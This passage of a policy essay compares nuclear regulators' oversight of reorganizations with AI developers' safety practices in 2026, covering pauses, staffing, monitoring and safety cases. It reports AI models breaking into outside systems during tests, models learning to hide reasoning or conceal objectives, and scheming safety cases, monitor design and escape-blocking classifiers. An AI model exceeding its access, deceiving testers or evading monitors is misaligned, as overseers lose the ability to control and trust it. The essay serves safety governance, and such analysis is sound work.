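Both developers also accepted delays for the sake of safety in 2026. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing it needed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules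 after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI went on to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slowed releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, later said that the training pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and that the company had acted without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

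On 30 November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would be longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

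If all of Anthropic's growth stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the third-quarter rate of 45% every three months, its revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. This is a rough upper limit, and the actual cost is probably much smaller because existing models keep selling. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei also acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing, which would make up some of the lost time.

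A pause in training therefore costs a developer less at first than a shutdown costs a reactor owner. The hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn nothing for six weeks and lose about $30 million, while Anthropic can keep selling its current models but risks falling behind. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the cost of the delay can't be judged from one day's trading.

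These decisions count against the view that competition always overrides safety. In October, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it briefly did. A company can still make good decisions like these while other parts of it slowly deteriorate. British Energy put some safety projects ahead of profitable work while it was losing specialists that it struggled to replace.

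### A growing workforce and a changing product

British Energy planned to cut a quarter of its staff while its reactors stayed much the same. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At least four in five of its employees must therefore have joined in those 21 months, and more if anyone left. Rapid hiring and rapid redundancy can both leave only a small part of the work being done by people who remember why the company does things as it does.

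Anthropic has also handed a large part of its work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Rai reports these figures from the company's filings:

- Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026.
- The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
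- The value of Claude's internal use, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded the monthly wage bill, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026.

These are Anthropic's own figures, in a document meant to attract investors. Anthropic could face legal penalties for false statements there, but it chose what to count, and 45 times as much code may be far less than 45 times as much useful work. The third figure also depends on Anthropic's own prices. Outside evidence supports the general direction. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to AI, WPXI reported.

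Having Claude write code that engineers must check resembles the English company's use of contractors to cover work that its remaining staff had to supervise. An engineer who could check a day's code in one hour in 2024 would need 45 hours to check 45 times as much at the same speed. Claude must therefore do some of the checking too, or the checking must become less thorough. Anthropic says it uses Claude to review code and automate safety audits.

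Nuclear contractors could make mistakes in a reactor's safety analysis, but the reactor itself played no part in producing it. Anthropic, by contrast, uses Claude to help build and test later versions of Claude. According to Nolan, the company warned investors that misbehaviour by the models it uses internally could undermine its safety research or introduce weaknesses into the training of future models.

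The product changes too. OpenAI tests models in isolated systems, then lets employees use them, then releases them, with a safety review before each step. Nuclear companies handle equipment changes in much the same way. The rules also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though it described many of the changes as clarifications. Britain's Licence Condition 36, by contrast, gained one new paragraph in about 25 years.

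Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a reorganization has even taken place. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Readers of the newspaper had only these two accounts. A British nuclear company would have had to put its proposal in writing if the change could affect safety, and inspectors could have asked to see it.

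Reorganization can also strengthen safety work. Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety while its next model is delayed, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from work on making models more capable.

### Who can stop the work

A nuclear company needs a licence, and regulators can shut down its reactors. In Britain they can also halt its reorganizations. American AI developers need no comparable licence to train or release a model. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market, but this power does not extend to the company's decisions about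 its staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore decided for themselves to pause, and they will also decide when to resume. Amodei wants Congress to change this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would make tests compulsory, place outside evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of development. Regulators could block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but left open who would enforce them. In 1995, by contrast, the American nuclear industry asked the NRC to loosen its rules. AI developers may want binding rules partly because the rules would also bind their competitors.

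### Arguments about the nuclear comparison

The best-known comparison is about international inspection. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, disagreed the following month in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*.

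The physical differences lend some support to the sceptics. Weapons-grade uranium is scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it, whereas a trained model is a file that somebody can copy. But these differences matter mainly for a treaty to stop dangerous technology from spreading, and much less for whether a company under commercial pressure can lose the people who understand its hazards.

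AI developers have already adopted one method common in the nuclear industry, the safety case. Anthropic credits safety cases as an inspiration for its 2024 policy, and OpenAI introduced them in 2026. This shows that the companies find the method useful, though not that it makes their models safer.

A safety case depends on understanding the hazard, and AI developers resemble the utilities less in this respect. Engineers know roughly what a reactor will do when a pump fails. They misjudged the corrosion at Davis-Besse, but inspecting the steel did not change how it behaved. In its policy, Anthropic allows for the possibility that AI models will increasingly detect and manipulate tests. The company also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment, meaning how far they act as people intend, might decline.

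A more basic objection is that good management may not be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wrote that Amodei has to assume that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agreed that careless developers would make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considered even Anthropic's standards far too low. His point applies to any comparison that treats AI as a hazard a well-run company can control, although he was not writing about nuclear power. Altman and Brockman likewise warned that people could lose control of a system whose abilities went far beyond their understanding, even if it shared their aims.

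If that is right, a developer with an excellent organization could still fail. But losing the people who test its models would make failure more likely, so the objection limits how much nuclear experience can help developers without making it irrelevant.

| Point of comparison | Utilities after liberalization | AI developers in 2026 | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Market price falls below costs | Rivals overtake with better models | Strong pressure, but to grow instead of to cut |
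| Fixed costs | Debt for plants already built | Commitments to buy future computing capacity | Close |
| Effect of rivals on safety duties | None on the duties in the licence | Company policies allow for weaker commitments | Little |
| Workforce | Shrinking, with experienced people leaving | At Anthropic, growing fast, with most people new | Opposite trend, similar risk of lost knowledge |
| Work done by others | Contractors | AI agents, including versions of the product itself | Partial |
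| Product | Changes little over decades | Changes with each new model | Little |
| Cost of stopping | Lost income from the first day | Possible loss of position, while older models keep selling | Partial |
| Power to stop work | Regulator, through the licence | Mostly the company; the EU can restrict or recall models | Little |
| Cost of the worst accident | Partly falls on the public | Could exceed what insurers can cover | Close |
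| Knowledge of the hazard | Extensive, though sometimes wrong | Limited, and models may learn to mislead tests | Little |

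## Which lessons carry over to AI developers

A nuclear practice can help an AI developer only if the developer has the conditions that made it work at a power station, or can find a substitute for them. Seven practices are worth testing this way. Nuclear companies and regulators review changes before they happen, keep a baseline, grade changes by what could go wrong, add up small changes, choose targeted indicators and use reviewers outside the line of command. In Britain the regulator can also stop a change. The conclusions here are inferred from the nuclear record and developers' disclosures, not from trials at AI companies.

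### Whether the safety case includes the developer

All seven practices treat the organization as part of what has to be safe, as nuclear safety cases do when they depend on staffing. The usual definition of an AI safety case covers only the product. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines it as an argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a specific setting. A developer could meet that definition with tests of the model, without mentioning the people who run the tests.

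Safety arguments for AI models also depend on the developer's staff. In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that dealt with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that Gemini fell short on at least one of these. It set the bar for stealth so high because, it said, oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The safety case therefore relies on a claim about how well organizations, including Google, oversee their employees.

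Six outside reviewers, who worked on the case one day a week for three months, reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that Google DeepMind had given no worked examples or data for this claim. They also knew of companies where ordinary oversight had failed without anyone hiding anything. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code, sent more than four million unintended orders within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

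The reviewers could not tell which teams would use Gemini, what oversight applied to them, or whether the case extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also described how harm could start inside the company if staff come to rely too heavily on AI, the company's defences weaken, and a later model exploits the weakness.

The same reviewers praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument more openly than most developers. Other developers may be making similar assumptions where nobody can check them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 50% for explaining its assumptions because its safety framework acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not state them.

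Researchers who work on safety cases in other industries want AI developers' safety cases to cover more. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) pointed out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a conventional safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning, while the AI versions mostly justify releasing a finished model. They criticized an earlier paper by Hilton and colleagues for implying that an organization's culture matters only to arguments about less capable systems. They think a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organization around it. The British nuclear record supports this view, since inspectors worried about British Energy's shrinking expertise even while they considered its reactors safe to run.

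A company can also have a good safety case that the decision-maker does not understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warned that this becomes more likely as decisions speed up and AI writes more of the documents. They proposed that decision-makers show they can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise the safety case's argument, and list what they do not understand. This is close to the British inspectors' test of whether a team that managed contractors could still do the work itself. But Barrett and colleagues had designed their tests mainly around a fictional robotics company and had not yet given them to anyone.

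A developer could cover its organization in its safety case by including claims about staffing. For example, it might claim that a person reads each transcript (the record of what a model did during a task) within one working day of an automated monitor flagging it. If the company later cut too many readers to meet that deadline, it would have to revise the case. This would help only if managers were willing to change their plans when the safety case didn't support them. Otherwise they would produce what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

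### Two reorganizations to test the lessons

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and its use of AI agents had outgrown the usual access controls. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

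On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests, with their usual safeguards deliberately off, in another company's test environment that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote that its spring effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, which relied on Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months.

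In the other example, which is invented, a developer has 20 people who test its models before release. Each year they spend 1,600 working days running tests and reading transcripts, 1,200 designing new tests and 800 investigating strange results. That is 3,600 of the team's 4,000 working days, at 200 per person. The company wants AI agents to run the tests and read all 100,000 transcripts a year, of which people could read only a sample. It would then cut the team to 12.

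Twelve people have 2,400 working days between them. Designing tests and investigating results would still take 2,000 of those days, which leaves 400 for checking the agents. If the agents flag 2% of transcripts and a person needs an hour to check each one, checking takes 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour days, so the plan works on paper. If the agents flag 5%, checking takes 625 days and the plan fails.

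### Reviewing a change before it happens

Prior review worked for nuclear companies partly because their reorganizations had start dates, so someone had to write a plan that inspectors could read before anyone left. ONR expects a British licensee to submit a change in the second of its four categories at least 20 working days ahead. Both of the AI examples also have a start date, so a developer could write and submit a plan. Four weeks is a long time in AI, where Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, but the notice period would delay the reorganization without delaying the next model.

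Many changes at an AI company don't happen on a specific date. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) calls reviews built around separate events "structurally inadequate" for teams that work with AI agents, because the risks can change between releases.

Suppose the invented company approves its agents in March and replaces the model behind them in May, which would be like a nuclear company's contractor replacing its entire staff overnight. Because the team's size and duties stay the same, nobody files a proposal.

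A developer can treat a new model, or new permissions for AI agents, as a change that needs review. It could also borrow from how ONR treats companies building new reactors, which resemble AI developers more than British Energy did. ONR accepts that these companies grow quickly and may not get their organization right the first time. It asks for arrangements that help them develop, and expects those arrangements to have been working for about 12 months before it decides on a licence.

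Review can also become a formality. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They concluded that an organization can complete all its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. This is a reason to keep reviews few and specific. Prior review carries over, but limited to the teams that a safety case relies on and extended to changes in the agents.

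A review of Anthropic's April move would have examined what work the engineers and researchers were leaving undone. Pausing most new features handled this well for the product teams, because it reduced their work as their numbers fell. By contrast, British Energy's English subsidiary cut its staff while its workload stayed the same. The review might also have examined where else the company ran models without safeguards, though this question is much easier to think of after July.

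### A baseline of work, including the agents' share

British licensees could write a baseline because their licences and safety cases specified what they had to be able to do. Most of their posts also lasted for years. Anthropic has no such licence and has been hiring so fast that a list of posts would be out of date almost as soon as it was finished.

A list of safety tasks would stay accurate longer than an organization chart, because somebody has to test new models for dangerous abilities and read what the monitors flag no matter who runs the evaluation team. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* proposes a table for teams that work with AI agents, which gives each neglected area an owner, a trigger for noticing trouble and a person with authority to contain it. Developers could use the same three columns for safety work. They would need to include work across departments,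 since Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that many of its safety goals depend on coordination between departments.

Such a list might have exposed a gap at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that should stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A list of every place where the filters had to run, with a named person checking each one, would have given somebody a reason to look, unless the person compiling it had also forgotten the contractors.

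The baseline carries over in changed form, as a record of work and the people or agents who do it. In the invented team, it should record which tests depend on one expert and what would happen if the agents stopped working. The British inspectors' old question also applies. When did one of the 12 last read a full set of transcripts without an agent's help? If that was two years ago, the company can no longer tell whether the agents read well.

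### Grading improvements by how they could fail

Companies can grade a change by the harm it could do without estimating the chance of an accident, so an AI developer can use this method as well as a nuclear company can. In borderline cases, ONR tells companies to choose the higher category.

Anthropic's move needed a grade even though it was meant to improve security, because 150 engineers who were new to the work and changing the company's defences in a hurry could also have weakened them. The end of the effort needed a grade as well, because it loses staff when product engineers go back to their old jobs, and ONR lists a significant cut to a team with a safety role as an example of its second category. Anthropic's exit criteria addressed this by requiring each team to finish its work before leaving. They could cover only the dangers the company had thought of, and a few weeks after most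 teams had met the criteria, the company learned of the incidents in its evaluations.

The hypothetical cut to the evaluation team would fall into at least the second category, because it removes 40% of a team with a safety role. Having agents read the transcripts might put it in the first, which includes large-scale outsourcing of a function important to safety. The grade depends on what would happen if the agents missed something, even though the managers could fairly say that agents reading every transcript would be better than people reading a sample, and that may be the most likely result.

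Grading organizational changes by potential harm carries over to AI developers as it stands. It could delay urgent improvements. Anthropic thought its defences were already falling behind in April, and a month of paperwork would have left the holes open longer. But a reviewer can examine an urgent change while it is happening, as long as the company can still reverse it.

### Adding up small changes

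A nuclear regulator can assess the combined effect of small organizational changes if the company keeps its original baseline and a register of every change since. AI developers already keep detailed records of changes to their code. Outsiders cannot see whether developers also record changes to their teams, but they can compare published versions of the developers' safety policies.

*Silent Revision* (2026) lists changes that developers made with little or no explanation. OpenAI added a footnote to the second version of its Preparedness Framework under which a model made by compressing or further training a model below the "High" risk threshold would ordinarily need no extra safety measures. OpenAI left the footnote out of its list of 12 changes. Between February and August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, without explanation.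 Another developer first promised to update its safety case through adversarial testing, then said only that it "may" update its safety cases if it deemed this necessary. Each edit is small, and some may have had good reasons, but a reader who checks only the latest version would not know about the earlier promises.

Small technical changes can build up in the same way. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks for its models faster than it could check them. It found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized models for their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide that reasoning. The company traced this to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had accumulated over time. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and returned the flagged tasks to use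 only after fixing them. ONR similarly tells nuclear companies to regularly review the total effect of their organizational changes.

The freeze began in the same month that the 150 engineers moved. Some researchers were leaving model training for security work while others were rebuilding the training tasks. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the two efforts competed for the same people, but a reviewer following the IAEA's advice on simultaneous changes would have asked.

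Adding up small changes carries over even to developers whose teams are growing, provided that they compare staff with workload as well as with last year's headcount. A growing team can still have fewer people relative to its work. If the invented evaluation team doubled from 20 to 40 people while the number of transcripts rose fivefold, each person would have two and a half times as many to deal with. The load would be the same if the company had cut the original team to eight and the number of transcripts had not changed.

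### Indicators that test the checkers

A targeted indicator needs someone who knows how a change might fail, and a normal level to compare it with. Developers have plenty of data, because they can keep a transcript of everything an agent does, but they have more trouble knowing what to look for. Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

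Models may also learn to recognize tests, so after a reorganization it makes more sense to measure the people and agents doing the checking. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms. The invented company could track how many flags its staff dismiss, how long they spend on each and how many are waiting for review.

The team also needs to know what the agents miss. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 transcripts show a serious problem and the agents miss half of them. If they flag 2,000 transcripts, the other 98,000 contain the 50 they missed. A person who reads 500 of those at random has about a 77% chance of finding none, after 62 days of work. A check that takes less work is to plant 40 transcripts with known problems among the rest. If the agents miss half of those too, the team will see about 20 misses in the first round.

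Planted transcripts can test only for known problems. Anthropic met a similar limit when it had Claude develop ways to correct bad behaviour in models. It rejected a method only if the method damaged a limited set of abilities chosen beforehand, so a method could have passed while damaging something else. Targeted indicators carry over in changed form. They can show whether the checking is getting worse, but developers should not treat a model's good test results as proof that a smaller team is enough.

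### A reviewer with nothing to gain

Reviewers in nuclear power could come from another department or another utility, because many people understood reactors and did not stand to gain from the change. AI has fewer such people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports an immediate shortage of organizations qualified to audit leading developers, though it predicts that demand will create more, as happened with companies that test products. It recommends that auditors check whether a company has a culture of actively looking for hidden faults, as well as safety policies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) found that audits of organizational safety were not common in AI.

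The review of Google DeepMind's safety case is evidence that outsiders can be useful even with limited access. In about four person-months, the reviewers found problems that affected what the case could support. Anthropic also planned to have METR review the July incidents independently. That review would cover what the models did, but to judge a reorganization METR would need different information, such as workloads and lists of who can do what.

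For the hypothetical cut, the reviewer should not report to the manager whose budget would shrink. The company also should not rely on an AI agent built from the same model as the agents under review, because both may miss the same problems. Until there are more outside auditors, someone from another part of the company who reports to the board could do the review.

The reviewer also needs authority. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) observes that a safety practice changes what happens only if authority and incentives support it, and that it matters whether a company has agreed beforehand to treat a particular concern as decisive. The invented company could agree in advance to stop the cut if the agents miss more than four of the 40 planted transcripts. Its managers would then find it harder to explain away a bad result in the week the savings are due. Independent review carries over to AI developers,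 although they will have trouble finding enough reviewers.

### An outside power to stop the change

The British nuclear regulator's power to halt a reorganization depends on a licence and on inspectors who understand the work. AI developers face no equivalent in America or the EU. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, and the framework covers models the company has deployed externally and some internal uses.

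A developer's voluntary pause is no substitute for a binding requirement, because the developer can lift it at will. OpenAI's hold on many computing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems was such a pause. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national safety rules based on model capabilities. Such rules might not cover a decision to shrink the team that measures those capabilities.

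Even if a law allowed it, halting a reorganization might do more harm at an AI developer than at a nuclear company. The regulator could order the invented company to keep its 20 evaluators, but it could not stop them from leaving for a rival during the inquiry. An inexperienced regulator might also stop a helpful change. Freezing Anthropic's move in April, for example, would have kept 150 engineers out of security work when the company most wanted them there. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, a recent official review heavily criticized the British nuclear sector's approach to risk as too cautious. ONR expects to use its power to halt a reorganization only rarely.

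This practice does not carry over for now. A duty to notify a regulator in writing of cuts to a safety team would be easier to adopt, and the regulator could learn from the notices before it had the power to stop a change.

### What each kind of oversight would ask

The British and American approaches would lead regulators to ask the invented company for different things.

| | Prior control | Performance-based oversight |
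|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | A baseline of the testing work and a written case that 12 people are enough | Nothing about the team |
| In the first months | Proof that the agents read as well as people, before each group of staff leaves | Reports of incidents and test results for each model |
| Would probably catch | A plan that works only if the agents flag 2% of transcripts | A rise in failures that users or outsiders report |
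| Would probably miss | Problems that start without a reorganization | Lost skills that nobody has needed yet |

The first approach gives the company a reason to do the calculations before it dismisses anyone. It is weaker after approval, when the model behind the agents may change several times. Under the American approach, a regulator could track results through those changes, but, as at a nuclear plant, the company would be cutting the people who find the failures.

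Anthropic's incidents expose a gap in both prior control and performance-based oversight. An outside test environment could be left open to the internet without any reorganization, so prior control would have had nothing to review except the security effort that overlooked the problem. Performance-based oversight would have depended on Anthropic noticing it. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to Casar's office, it began reviewing evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

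Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A later reorganization could remove that person's post. A regulator that had asked for a baseline would know that someone has to be there to answer the alerts, and one that also collected results could ask how quickly the alerts are answered.
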